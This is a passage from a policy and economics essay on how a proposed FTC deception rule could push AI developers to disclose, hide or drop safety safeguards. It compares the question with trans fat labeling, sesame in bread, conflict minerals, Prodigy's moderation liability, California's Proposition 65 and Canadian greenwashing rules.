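| Relabel it as a technical limit | q × G + c: the chance of exposure times a larger loss, plus the cost of maintaining the account | 10% × 300 + 1 | 31 |
| Withdraw the claim it contradicts | w: the value of the lost advertising | 12 | 12 |

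F is mostly the cost of lawyers, staff time, bad publicity and a long-term order, because a first act of deception normally brings no fine. G is larger because a developer that relabels makes an express false statement about its product, which the FTC presumes to be material. With these numbers, relabeling would be the cheapest way to keep the safeguard only if the chance of exposure were below 2 percent.

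Suppose a chatbot withholds information about lethal doses from users who seem suicidal, and dropping this safeguard would cost the developer 40. The developer discloses it instead, because disclosure costs only 7. A vendor that adjusts its hiring tool to narrow a gap between demographic groups might lose only 2 by dropping the adjustment, so the vendor drops it. In general, a developer drops a safeguard when h, the cost of dropping it, is less than the cost of the cheapest way to keep it, which is 7 here.

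The next table varies the conditions and adds a third safeguard, cautious medical answers, which would cost 8 to drop.

| Conditions | Self-harm safeguard (h = 40) | Medical caution (h = 8) | Demographic adjustment (h = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Disclose, 7 | Disclose, 7 | Drop, 2 |
| Chance of enforcement rises to 15% | Disclose, 7 | Disclose, 7 | Drop, 2 |
| Prominent notice raises d to 20 | Keep in silence, 10 | Drop, 8 | Drop, 2 |
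| Both changes together | Withdraw the claim, 12 | Drop, 8 | Drop, 2 |
| Safe harbor sets p to zero | Keep in silence, 0 | Keep in silence, 0 | Keep in silence, 0 |

Tougher enforcement alone changes nothing here, because the developer can avoid liability by paying 7 for a notice. Cheap disclosure therefore limits how many safeguards the developer will drop to avoid liability. If a notice is expensive, the developer drops its medical caution and hides its self-harm safeguard, so users lose the first and aren't told about the second. Under a safe harbor, the developer keeps all three safeguards without disclosing them.

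### Where the numbers could mislead

The comparison treats a notice as equally costly for every safeguard, which is unlikely. An employer that fears a discrimination suit may prefer a hiring tool that corrects for bias, in which case disclosure would win the vendor customers. If d fell below 1, the vendor would disclose the demographic adjustment instead of dropping it. The National Consumer Law Center cites a poll in which 75 percent of people supported making companies prove that AI systems used for housing, loan and job decisions do not discriminate. But support for such a law does not show what employers would pay for.

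The wording of the notice also affects how many customers a developer loses. It might lose few by stating that its chatbot leaves out lethal doses when a user seems suicidal. It would probably lose more with the general notice about competing objectives that the FTC described, because users who have no interest in lethal doses might take it as a warning about every answer.

Some disclosures also weaken the safeguard. If a developer explains which signs of distress make its chatbot withhold dosage information, a suicidal user learns what to leave out of the question. The developer could announce that such a safeguard exists without describing its triggers, but the FTC is more likely to find a vaguer notice inadequate.

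The developer can also choose a middle option between silence and a prominent notice, which is to publish its policy where few users will look. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, points to OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to respond with erotica or gore, among many other directions. Suppose a page like this costs 1 and reduces the chance of enforcement only from 5 to 4 percent. Its total cost is 9, which is more than a cheap prominent notice but less than silence. If the FTC's standard makes the prominent notice cost 21, the developer of the self-harm safeguard will publish the page and accept the remaining risk. Without guidance on what the FTC would accept, r is larger for any notice short of the most conspicuous.

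A developer usually has more than one safeguard, and some costs do not grow with the number. A company that withdraws its promise of the best possible answers might protect every safeguard that contradicts the promise. If it has two safeguards like the one for self-harm, prominent notices are expensive, and the FTC could bring a separate case over each safeguard, then staying silent costs 20 and withdrawing the promise still costs 12. The company would keep both safeguards and stop advertising accuracy. But the FTC also relies on an implied promise, so withdrawing the slogans might not remove all of the risk.

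The chance of enforcement also differs by company. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF contrast the administration's hostility toward Anthropic with its treatment of xAI, whose Grok chatbot at one point repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. They say the FTC never investigated xAI over Grok's behavior. If xAI put its chance of enforcement at 1 percent, its expected loss from silence would be only 2, and it would have no reason to disclose even a safeguard that others were disclosing. The Washington Legal Foundation adds that state officials enforce their own deception laws and may disagree with the FTC about what is true, and that a future Commission could penalize the opposite kind of bias. A developer that expects such a reversal has less reason to drop a safeguard, particularly one that took months to train.

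Finally, h includes only what the developer pays. If the vendor drops the demographic adjustment, rejected applicants might lose far more than $2 million in wages, but h excludes that loss because they are not the vendor's customers. State law can shift part of it to the vendor. If dropping the adjustment led to 1,000 violations at Colorado's maximum penalty of $20,000 each, the vendor would owe another $20 million, and disclosure would cost less. EPIC's prediction therefore depends on whether developers believe the FTC's claim that Section 5 overrides such laws.

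### Why some sellers disclose without a legal duty

So far, a developer that stays silent loses nothing unless the FTC acts. Buyers can also punish silence if they ask why a seller has said nothing. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, showed how buyers' suspicion can force sellers to reveal what they know.

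Suppose used cars are worth anything from nothing to $10,000, with every value equally common. Each dealer knows what its car is worth and can prove it with a free certificate. If no dealer shows one, buyers pay the average, $5,000. Dealers with cars worth more than that then show their certificates to get a higher price. Buyers realize that the remaining cars are worth less than $5,000 and offer $2,500 for them, so dealers with cars worth between $2,500 and $5,000 show their certificates too. The price of a car sold without a certificate keeps falling until only the dealer with the worst car has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this process unraveling.

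Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) explained why it can stop partway. Verrecchia studied managers whose information would also help competitors, which made disclosure costly. In the car market, suppose a certificate costs $1,000 and dealers stay silent about cars worth less than t. Buyers pay t/2, the average value of those cars, for any car without a certificate. A dealer whose car is worth exactly t gets t − $1,000 with a certificate and t/2 without one. These are equal when t is $2,000. Cars worth less than that sell without certificates for $1,000 each, and buyers cannot tell the worst of them from one worth $1,900. If the certificate cost $3,000, dealers would stay silent about every car worth less than $6,000.

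A penalty for silence has the opposite effect. If each silent dealer expects to lose $300 to enforcement, the two payoffs are equal when t − 1,000 = t/2 − 300, and t falls to $1,400. Enforcement therefore increases disclosure in this market, just as a cheaper certificate would. Unlike a dealer, who cannot change a car's history, an AI developer can remove a constraint, so the same penalty may lead the developer to change the product instead of describing it more honestly.

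Unraveling also requires buyers to suspect that a silent seller is hiding something, and the FTC's account of users suggests that they don't suspect this. If people trust chatbots as much as the agency believes, a developer loses nothing by staying quiet and the market will not force disclosure, which strengthens the case for a rule. The National Consumer Law Center disputes this account. It cites a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 76 percent of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. It adds that the study behind the FTC's figure on unchecked answers could track only 11 of 24 relevant user behaviors and could not detect checks made outside the chat. But general distrust is not enough for unraveling, because someone who worries about invented facts may never have wondered whether the developer told the chatbot to leave something out.

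Sayyed thinks competition deters some deception, because many chatbots are inexpensive, people use them repeatedly and outsiders publish test results almost at once. In its 1983 statement, the FTC said it would look closely before issuing a complaint about inexpensive, frequently bought products that buyers can easily evaluate, because sellers depend on repeat customers. Sayyed concedes that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others. Answers with hidden omissions are among the hardest.

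### Safeguards that some buyers want and others resent

Every car buyer in the example prefers a more valuable car, but AI users disagree about safeguards, so a notice that attracts one customer can put off another.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot with a self-harm safeguard has 100 users, of whom 60 want the safeguard and 40 resent it. Each pays $20 a month if they believe the chatbot suits them, and otherwise takes a $10 plan. If the developer discloses the safeguard, it earns 60 × $20 plus 40 × $10, or $1,600 a month. If it stays silent, it earns $2,000 when everyone assumes the chatbot suits them and $1,000 when everyone assumes it doesn't. If the same share of each group assumes it doesn't, disclosure earns more than silence only when that share exceeds 40 percent.

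The developer could also drop the safeguard and advertise that, which would bring in $1,400. With these users, it would rather keep the safeguard. If only 30 of them wanted the safeguard, an openly unfiltered chatbot would earn $1,700 and an openly protected one $1,300. The developer would then have a commercial reason to drop the safeguard even without a deception rule, unless dropping it caused more than $400 a month in lawsuits and other costs.

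Unraveling can happen even when buyers disagree about what they want. One company can advertise protection while another advertises unfiltered answers, and each attracts the users it suits. People then have more reason to wonder about a third company that advertises neither. Silence benefits a developer most when it sells a mass-market chatbot to users who want different things and do not ask.

Such a developer could also let users decide whether to turn a filter on. The FTC's objection to steering should not apply to a filter that users chose. This would work for explicit fiction or blunt feedback on an essay, but not for the self-harm safeguard, because the people most likely to turn it off may be the ones it protects.

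### A reason not to test

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that sellers already know how good their products are. In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell studied companies that have to pay to find out. They concluded that a duty to disclose known risks gives buyers more of the information companies have, but can lead companies to learn less.

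Suppose buyers would value a heater at $100 if they knew it was safe and $60 if they knew it was risky. The two possibilities are equally likely, and testing costs $3 per heater. An untested heater sells for $80. If the law makes the manufacturer publish any result, a tested heater sells for $100 half the time and $60 the other half. The average is still $80, so the manufacturer makes $3 more per heater by not testing.

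If the manufacturer may hide a bad result, it gets $100 after a good one and the price of an unlabeled heater after a bad one. While buyers still pay $80 for unlabeled heaters, a manufacturer that tests earns an average of $90, or $87 after paying for the test. As more manufacturers test, buyers grow suspicious of unlabeled heaters and the price falls toward $60. Testing is still profitable at that price, because a manufacturer that tests averages $77 after costs and one that doesn't gets $60. Voluntary disclosure can therefore lead to more testing, although it lets some companies conceal what they find. Polinsky and Shavell found that either rule could be better for consumers overall. The difference disappears if companies are strictly liable, meaning they pay for all the harm their products cause even if they took reasonable care. Buyers then have no reason to pay less for a risky heater,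 so the manufacturer gains nothing by hiding the risk.

The argument also applies to softer kinds of safety tuning, whose effects the developer may not know. If the developer had doctors check whether medical caution makes answers worse, and they found that it did, it would have to disclose the caution, drop it, or leave it undisclosed while holding a document that an investigator could use. Without the test, it can more plausibly say that the caution corrects for the model's errors. This incentive not to test gives a mechanism for the National Consumer Law Center's prediction about bias testing, which the Center's own evidence does not provide.

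But a deception rule differs from the duty that Polinsky and Shavell studied, because it does not require a company to publish everything it learns. Ignorance offers only limited protection, since good intentions are no defense, but it helps more than usual here because the FTC focuses on deliberate steering. By law, companies also need evidence for the factual claims they advertise, so a developer that promises accurate medical answers needs tests to support the promise. If it prefers not to test, it can withdraw the promise, at cost w. Developers also test models to improve them, so skipping the tests would make their products worse.

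Lending law offers a way to protect testing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act encourages lenders to test their own systems for discrimination, as the National Consumer Law Center notes. Under the act's Regulation B, the government cannot obtain the results of qualifying tests if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. A similar privilege would let an AI developer measure how its safeguards affect its system's answers without creating evidence against itself. Users would not necessarily learn the results, because a lender that fixes the problem may keep them private.

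## Disclosure rules that led firms to remove what they had to disclose

The cost comparison used invented numbers, but real ones exist in other industries where lawmakers have required companies to disclose something they could instead remove. A duty to disclose differs from a ban on deception, but under either rule a company can change its product so that it has nothing to explain. Trans fat, sesame and conflict minerals are well-known cases because companies did change what they sold or bought, so they show how removal happens, not how common it is. A 1995 libel suit against the online service Prodigy involved no disclosure rule, but Prodigy's position came closest to that of a developer with a safeguard.

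### Trans fat labels

Artificial trans fat comes from partially hydrogenated oil, which manufacturers make by treating vegetable oil with hydrogen until it is semisolid. The oil improves the texture and shelf life of packaged food, but eating it raises the risk of heart disease. In July 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered food companies to list the grams of trans fat per serving on their labels by January 1, 2006. Companies could list amounts below 0.5 grams per serving as "0 g". The rule did not limit how much of the oil they could use.

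Van Camp, Hooker and Lin report in *Changes in fat contents of US snack foods* (2012) that the FDA expected margarine makers to change their recipes and shoppers to choose differently, but did not anticipate a significant reduction in trans fat in other foods. They compared the ingredient lists of about 5,000 chips and cookies that went on sale between 2001 and 2009. The share containing partially hydrogenated oil fell by 45 percentage points for chips and 42 for cookies.

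Chip makers switched mainly to sunflower and other vegetable oils. Cookie makers turned to palm oil, which is high in saturated fat, and the average new cookie gained about half a gram of saturated fat per 30-gram serving. That increase was barely statistically significant and not typical of the food industry. Rahkovsky, Martinez and Kuchler (2012), in *New Food Choices Free of Trans Fats*, found that new foods without trans fat generally also had less saturated fat, less sodium and fewer calories.

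Otite, Jacobson and colleagues (2013), in *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods*, identified 360 brand-name foods with at least 0.5 grams of trans fat per serving in 2007 and tracked the 270 still on sale in 2011. Companies had reduced the trans fat in 66 percent of these, and the average for the 270 fell from 1.9 to 0.9 grams. But they seem to have put much of the effort into qualifying for the "0 g" label, which is allowed below 0.5 grams. Of the 146 products that got below that threshold, half still contained partially hydrogenated oil, including every doughnut and muffin in the sample. The products still above it in 2011 averaged 1.9 grams, the same as the whole group four years earlier.

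Progress also slowed, from a 30 percent reduction in the first year to 3 percent in the last. Companies brought all 18 potato products down to half a gram or less by 2008, while the average for popcorn fell only from 4.5 to 3.8 grams. The most likely explanation is that companies reformulated the easy products first and left the difficult ones alone.

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries. Labeling reduced the artificial trans fat in products by 64.3 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is wide (37.5 to 91.1 percent) because only three studies measured this. Sodium fell by 8.9 percent, based on four studies. Calories, saturated fat, sugar and fiber in products did not change significantly, though few studies had measured them. Food companies therefore did not usually respond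 to a label by removing what it disclosed. In the studies covered by *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, trans fat fell only under labels that endorse healthier products.

Dariush Mozaffarian, the meta-analysis's senior author, said in Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018) that trans fat and sodium are additives, which companies may find easier to alter than the fat or calories naturally in the ingredients. System prompts and filters are similar, because a developer can remove them without retraining the model.

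Food companies faced other pressures besides the label. New York City, Philadelphia and California restricted trans fat during the same years, and Van Camp and colleagues found that news coverage peaked in 2007, a year after the labeling deadline. The USDA Economic Research Service attributed the decline in trans fat to both labeling and media attention, and reported that average trans fat in new bakery products fell by 73 percent between 2005 and 2010. None of these figures isolates the label's effect, nor can the studies that lack a comparison group.

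Removing trans fat was good for the public because it is harmful. If a disclosure rule led developers to remove a self-harm safeguard, users would lose that protection.

### Sesame in bread

An estimated 0.23 percent of Americans are allergic to sesame. To help them, Congress passed the Food Allergy Safety, Treatment, Education, and Research (FASTER) Act in 2021. From January 1, 2023, companies had to declare sesame on packaged food as they already did for eight other major allergens, including milk and peanuts.

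A bakery that makes plain buns and sesame buns on the same line may get stray seeds in the plain ones. It can clean the line thoroughly between batches and sell the plain buns without a sesame label, but it may face a recall or a lawsuit if it misses some seeds. It can print "may contain sesame", but this warning is voluntary and does not excuse poor cleaning. Or it can add a little sesame to the plain buns and list it as an ingredient. The label is then accurate and the bakery no longer has to keep sesame out, but people allergic to sesame can no longer eat the buns.

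Some large companies sold bread with added sesame, including the restaurant chains Chick-fil-A, Wendy's and Olive Garden (Allergic Living, *Bread Suppliers ‘Adding Sesame’ as Seed Becomes Top Allergen*, 2022). Flowers Foods, which makes Wonder bread, announced that all its buns and rolls would contain sesame, though its Canyon Bakehouse brand stayed sesame-free. Chick-fil-A said that no sesame-free supplier could consistently meet its needs. Olive Garden later changed suppliers after complaints, and its breadsticks are sesame-free again.

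Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres, in *Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling*, measured how far the practice spread. They used a Department of Agriculture database of ingredient lists for products that account for about 85 percent of US food and beverage sales. Of the products that contained sesame at any time between 2017 and October 2024, more than 95 percent contained it throughout. Among the rest, the researchers counted 240 additions of sesame and 182 removals. Firms made 59 percent of the additions and half of the removals in 2023, the law's first year.

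Bread and buns made up 69 percent of the additions but only 30 percent of the removals. The approximate numbers of products, worked out from these percentages, show a clear split:

| Type of food | Added sesame | Removed sesame |
|---|---|---|
| Bread and buns | 166 | 55 |
| Everything else | 74 | 127 |

Outside baked goods, companies removed sesame more often than they added it, as the response to trans fat labels might suggest. In bread, where flour and loose seeds make contamination hard to prevent, they added it three times as often as they removed it. The same law therefore led companies to add or remove sesame depending on the cost of keeping it out.

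The count includes some ordinary recipe changes, since about four in ten additions happened outside 2023, and it would miss a product relaunched under a new barcode. It also treats a national brand of hamburger buns the same as a little-known cracker. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues note that many of the products were major brands or store brands, so 240 additions could affect a large share of the bread people buy.

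The American Bakers Association, a trade group, said its members had acted for "consumer safety, not cost savings". In a letter to lawmakers, it argued that even the best cleaning could not always remove every trace of such a small seed, according to Allergic Living's *FDA Criticized for Response to Bakers Adding Sesame Allergen* (2023). The risk of contamination was real. The FDA recorded 115 recalls over sesame between January 2012 and September 2024, 46 percent of them in 2023. *WinCo Foods LLC Issues Allergy Alert on Undeclared Sesame in Hoagie Rolls* (2026), a notice on the FDA's website, shows that such recalls continued in October 2026.

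But the safety argument does not explain why bakeries with separate facilities could not use them for sesame-free bread. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, reported in *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages* (Califf, 2023) that a number of manufacturers had dedicated buildings, space or equipment to sesame-free production. Jason Linde of Food Allergy Research & Education (FARE), a nonprofit, called the bakers' letter "ludicrous and unbelievable".

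Companies had signaled this response years earlier. After Congress passed the original allergen labeling law in 2004, a survey of 59 food manufacturers for the FDA indicated that they would increasingly use allergen labels for ingredients they had added on purpose. In 2016 Kellogg's planned to add peanut flour to crackers that had contained no peanuts.

The FDA disapproved of adding sesame but did not prohibit it. Before the law took effect, an agency spokesperson told Allergic Living that adding sesame and declaring it was not a violation. Califf called the result "an outcome we do not support". The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, petitioned the agency in early 2023 to declare the practice illegal under its rules on preventing food hazards. The FDA's draft enforcement guidance, released a few months later, did not address the practice. Food Safety Magazine's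 *FDA Updates Guidance to Address Food Manufacturers Circumventing Allergen Cross-Contact Requirements* reports that the agency later added a chapter on avoiding cross-contact to its guidance for manufacturers.

The agency took a harder line on inaccurate labels. In a warning letter, it accused Bimbo Bakeries of listing sesame on four Sara Lee breads that had none in the recipe, according to Baking Business' *Cooperative approach required for sesame seed labeling rule challenges*. Sarah Sorscher of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, whom FARE quotes, called Bimbo's approach "a perverse response to food safety rules". A baker that declared sesame without using it could thus avoid trouble over the label by adding sesame to the recipe. Deception law could similarly let an AI developer drop a safeguard, as long as the developer's claims stayed accurate.

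The bakers asked the FDA to set a threshold below which traces of sesame would not count. Linde saw the request as an attempt to avoid responsibility. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues point out that some people react to very small amounts and that thresholds can be expensive to meet. Still, a bakery that knew how clean its line had to be would have less reason to give up on cleaning. Similarly, guidance on what counts as an adequate notice could give a developer less reason to drop a safeguard it wants to keep for fear that any notice will fall short.

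### Buyers who left Congo

Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have earned money from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which manufacturers use in electronics and jewelry. Congress tried to cut off that income by requiring disclosure. Under Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must inquire whether any of these metals in their products came from Congo or a neighboring country. In some cases they must also trace the metals' source and chain of custody. The law does not ban them from buying Congolese minerals.

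Tracing is difficult because smelters combine ore from many mines, and several companies may handle the metal before it reaches the manufacturer. A company could avoid the hardest part of tracing by buying only from suppliers that used no ore from the region. This hurt honest Congolese miners as well as those who paid armed groups, because a distant buyer could not easily tell the two apart.

Many buyers left before the SEC had put the provision into effect. Seay's *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?* (January 2012) described a de facto ban on Congolese mineral exports. The number of miners who had lost their work is very uncertain, somewhere between tens of thousands and 2 million. The Congolese government also contributed by suspending mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Still, the episode suggests that companies can react to a rule well before anyone enforces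 it, so AI developers could respond to the FTC proposal while it is still a draft.

Whether the law reduced violence is still disputed. Critics warned from the start that the boycott would deepen poverty and might worsen violence (Rockmore, 2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in *Conflict Minerals* (2024) that peace and security in Congo had not improved under the disclosure rule. But the fighting has many other causes, so this finding does not show what would have happened without the rule.

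*The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) found benefits from greater public attention to companies' disclosures. According to Altiorem's summary of the study, this attention led companies to source more responsibly, which reduced conflict in mining regions. Certified smelters played a key part. The result is compatible with the GAO's, because violence could fall around particular mines while security in the country as a whole failed to improve.

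The boycott may also have been temporary. The Enough Project, an advocacy group that supports the law, reports that Eric Kajemba, a civil society leader in eastern Congo, signed a 2014 open letter about the law's "unintended and damaging consequences" but later joined a coalition that urged the SEC not to suspend it. The Enough Project also cites the researchers Koch and Kinsbergen, who concluded that the effects of the de facto embargo were fading. One plausible reason is that certification made it cheaper to show where minerals came from, so companies had less need to avoid the region.

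Even so, the GAO estimated that 62 percent of the companies that went on to trace their minerals in 2023 told the SEC they could not determine the source, an answer that can satisfy the duty to report.

A developer may have a similar problem with its own model. Suppose a vendor has made dozens of adjustments to a hiring tool and cannot easily tell which ones make its predictions more accurate and which only narrow a gap between groups. Removing all of them might take less work than testing each one. Applicants would then lose the corrections that had made the tool both fairer and more accurate.

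### Prodigy and the cost of moderating

American defamation law treats a newspaper as the publisher of the letters it prints, so it can be liable for a reader's libel. A bookstore is a distributor and is generally liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a book was defamatory. In the 1990s, courts had to decide whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a bookstore.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a suit over an electronic newsletter on CompuServe's journalism forum, a federal court ruled that the online service was a distributor. Another company managed the forum, and CompuServe had no opportunity to review the newsletter before it appeared. The court therefore compared CompuServe to a library, bookstore or newsstand, in a passage quoted by the Digital Media Law Project.

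Prodigy had tried harder to control what its users posted. It marketed itself as a family-oriented service and likened its editorial control to a newspaper's. It issued content guidelines, used software to screen posts for offensive language, and contracted with "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. Then an anonymous user of its financial message board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, and the brokerage sued Prodigy.

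In May 1995, Justice Stuart Ain of the New York Supreme Court held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that Prodigy was a publisher. Ain agreed that message boards should generally have the same status as bookstores and libraries, but reasoned that Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" exposed it to greater liability. Prodigy argued that nobody could manually review 60,000 messages a day. The court held it responsible even though its controls fell far short of covering every message (Internet Library). By removing some posts, Prodigy had become liable for the ones it missed (Quartz, 2026).

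A service could reduce this risk by moderating less. Ain rejected the objection that networks would abandon control of their boards, reasoning that customers might pay enough for moderation to cover the added liability. That could work for a small service with devoted customers, but Prodigy's potential liability grew with every message its users posted, and a single libel could cost more than many families' combined subscriptions.

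There was little time to find out who was right, because Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit after Prodigy apologized, according to headlines listed by the Digital Media Law Project, and Congress changed the law in February 1996. Prodigy did tell the court that it had stopped reviewing all messages manually, but it said it had stopped long before the disputed posts. The case therefore shows a strong incentive to stop moderating but provides no good evidence that services acted on it.

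Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230(c)(1), a court may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Under Section 230(c)(2), a service is not liable for restricting access in good faith to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Under these rules, Prodigy could delete an insult without becoming liable for a libel it had overlooked, and the author of the insult would have difficulty suing over the deletion.

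Like the safe harbor that the Consumer Technology Association requested for AI safeguards, Section 230(c)(2) protects good-faith choices. It is broader than footnote 40 of the FTC proposal because it covers the removal of lawful but offensive material. But Section 230 may not help the chatbot's developer either, because Congress wrote it for material from other people and a chatbot composes its own answers. It also doesn't clearly cover promises a company makes about its own product.

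*Stratton Oakmont* is the closest match to safety tuning because the protective step itself increased the company's liability. The trans fat and conflict minerals laws targeted something harmful or suspect. Prodigy's customers wanted a cleaner message board, and providing one put the company in a worse legal position than a competitor that did less. The FTC proposal could do the same to a developer with a hidden safeguard, because a competitor without one has nothing to disclose.

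The comparison with *Stratton Oakmont* is weaker on disclosure. Prodigy had told the public about its moderation and advertised a "family-oriented" service, and the court counted both against it. Under a deception-based rule, the same openness would help a developer, so the incentive to drop a safeguard should be weaker under the FTC proposal than under *Stratton Oakmont*, unless an adequate notice would drive customers away.

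### Conditions for removal

The four cases suggest that removal becomes attractive when it is cheap, when the required label puts buyers off, or when the protective step itself brings liability. Not every case meets all three conditions.

| Case | Was the change cheap? | Did disclosure put buyers off? | Did protection bring liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans fat | For many foods | Yes | No |
| Sesame | Yes, compared with cleaning | Mainly people with the allergy | Yes, if sesame-free bread contained traces |
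| Conflict minerals | Yes, if other suppliers were available | Yes | Partly, because sourcing from honest Congolese miners required tracing |
| Prodigy | Yes | No, moderation attracted customers | Yes |
| Safety tuning | Depends on how the developer built it | Depends on the notice | Possibly, if users don't expect it and the developer doesn't tell them |

The most consistent condition across the cases is that the product was easy to change. For safety tuning, how technically difficult a safeguard is to remove has little to do with how much good it does. A developer under legal pressure might delete a system prompt's instruction about suicidal users but keep similar behavior trained into the model, even if the two protect users equally well.

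A firm's response to a disclosure rule depends partly on how many buyers the disclosure concerns. Trans fat labels warned every shopper about something unhealthy, which gave companies a reason to remove it. Sesame labels mattered mainly to a small group, so bakers could add sesame and lose few sales. A developer that drops a self-harm safeguard and openly advertises fewer restrictions might also lose few customers, because most users never need the protection. If it keeps the safeguard, a notice about it alone would matter to few users, like a sesame label, while a general warning about accuracy would be closer to a trans fat label because it would concern every user.

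Only some kinds of safety tuning create liability, and refusals to help with an attack probably don't. A demographic adjustment in a hiring tool comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The vendor may be able to switch it off, a notice disclosing it could make the tool sound less accurate, and the FTC has singled out this kind of adjustment. However, the second condition isn't met when employers want the correction.

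## Rules that led firms to warn too much or to say less

Companies can also change only what they tell people about a product, unlike a bakery that adds sesame to its buns, which changes the product itself. Some issue warnings so broad or frequent that they protect the company without informing anyone. California's cancer warnings are the best-known example. Others withdraw public claims that a regulator could hold against them, as Canada's 2024 rules on environmental advertising led oil companies to do.

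### Cancer warnings in California

Proposition 65, which California voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to a significant amount of any of the more than 900 chemicals that the state lists as causes of cancer or reproductive harm. The thresholds are low. For a carcinogen, the limit is the amount that would cause one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed to it over a lifetime, according to Polsky and Schwarzman's *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (2020).

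Private citizens bring most of the lawsuits. Anyone can sue a business that failed to warn, after giving it 60 days' notice, if no public prosecutor has taken up the case. The penalty can reach $2,500 per violation. The plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalty and can also recover legal fees. By 2017 private parties had sent more than 22,000 of these 60-day notices.

In court, the business has to prove that the exposure was below the limit. The state has published safe levels for only about 300 of the listed chemicals, and for the rest each side may hire experts to argue over the level. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, contends in *Proposition 65* that proving exposure was below the limit is rarely worth the cost, so companies settle or post a warning to be safe. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2017) counted 582 court settlements in 2015 worth $26.2 million, or about $45,000 each,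 with nearly 70 percent of the money going to plaintiffs' lawyers. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported 829 settlements in 2018 worth $35 million, or about $42,000 each.

Proposition 65 penalizes companies for leaving out a required warning but not for adding an unnecessary one. Suppose a company sells a mug whose glaze may contain traces of lead. Testing it and hiring an expert would cost $10,000, and a good result would not prevent a lawsuit. Printing a warning costs $500. If the warning deters few shoppers, the company will print it without finding out whether the mug is dangerous.

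Too many warnings can make each one useless. If 10 of 100 products pose a real risk and companies put warnings on 80, including 8 of the risky ones, then one in ten products is risky both among those with warnings and among those without. The Los Angeles Times described a similar problem in California's shops, where a product could present a high risk, a low risk or none, whether or not it had a warning. But no public agency verifies how many warnings businesses post, so nobody can say how close California has come to making them useless.

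The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), which runs the program, contributed to the problem by publishing approved wording that protects a business from lawsuits. One defense firm told its clients in 2002 that private enforcers were likely to challenge any other wording. OEHHA later approved a short version that gave the type of harm but did not have to name a chemical. Morgan Lewis' *California Updates Proposition 65’s Short-Form Safe Harbor Warnings* (2024) reports that the agency then became concerned about how many businesses were using the short version. In its 2021 *Initial Statement of Reasons*, OEHHA proposed limiting the short version to small labels and adding the chemical's name so that people could look it up. In November 2024, the state approved a revised rule that requires short warnings to name a chemical after a transition period.

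### Why companies also changed their products

There is good evidence that Proposition 65 also led companies to remove chemicals. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) describes a study based on interviews with 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. Seventy-eight percent said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Among the manufacturers, 63 percent said it also led to changes in products they sold outside California. Jennifer Ohayon, who led the study, described companies as "incredibly reluctant" to put a cancer label on a product.

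Interviewees may overstate how responsibly their industry behaves, but other evidence fits their account. Rechtschaffen and Williams, writing almost 20 years after the vote, acknowledged that some people had abused the law but documented reformulations that its enforcement had caused. The team that conducted the interviews also studied blood and urine samples. For 11 of the chemicals, it had measurements from before and after California listed them, and levels of most fell after the listing, as Scientific American's *California Told Companies to Label Toxic Chemicals. Instead They're Quietly Dropping Them* reports. Levels also fell in the rest of the country, which could be because companies changed their recipes everywhere or because something unrelated to California reduced exposure.

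Over-warning and reformulation can both be common because a warning hurts sales much more for some businesses than for others. Few drivers choose a parking garage by its cancer sign, and the owner can't change what is in car exhaust. A shampoo maker has more reason to reformulate, because its bottle would carry a cancer warning on the same shelf as competitors' bottles without one. By the same logic, an AI developer would over-disclose if users ignored its notices, but would consider dropping the safeguard if users took them seriously.

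The FTC proposal puts less pressure on developers to over-warn than Proposition 65 puts on California businesses, because private citizens cannot sue under Section 5 and the FTC does not accept fine print. Many state consumer protection laws do allow private suits, though, so a developer could still face some of the same pressure. Official guidance on wording would reduce the uncertainty that might lead a developer to drop a safeguard, but as California's experience shows, it would also give every developer the same sentence to copy, whatever its chatbot does.

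### Environmental claims in Canada

In June 2024 Canada's Parliament amended the Competition Act to combat greenwashing, which means making false or exaggerated claims about environmental benefits. A company that advertised the environmental benefits of its business activities, such as a plan to reach net-zero emissions, had to substantiate its claims using an internationally recognized methodology. The law did not specify which methodologies qualified. From June 2025 private parties could also apply to bring greenwashing cases before the Competition Tribunal.

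As the amendments became law, the Pathways Alliance, a group of Canada's largest oil-sands producers, removed all the content from its website and social media accounts. Some of its members took down their own environmental material. The alliance blamed uncertainty about the new rules, but it had another reason to be careful, because the Competition Bureau was already investigating one of the alliance's advertising campaigns after a complaint from Greenpeace.

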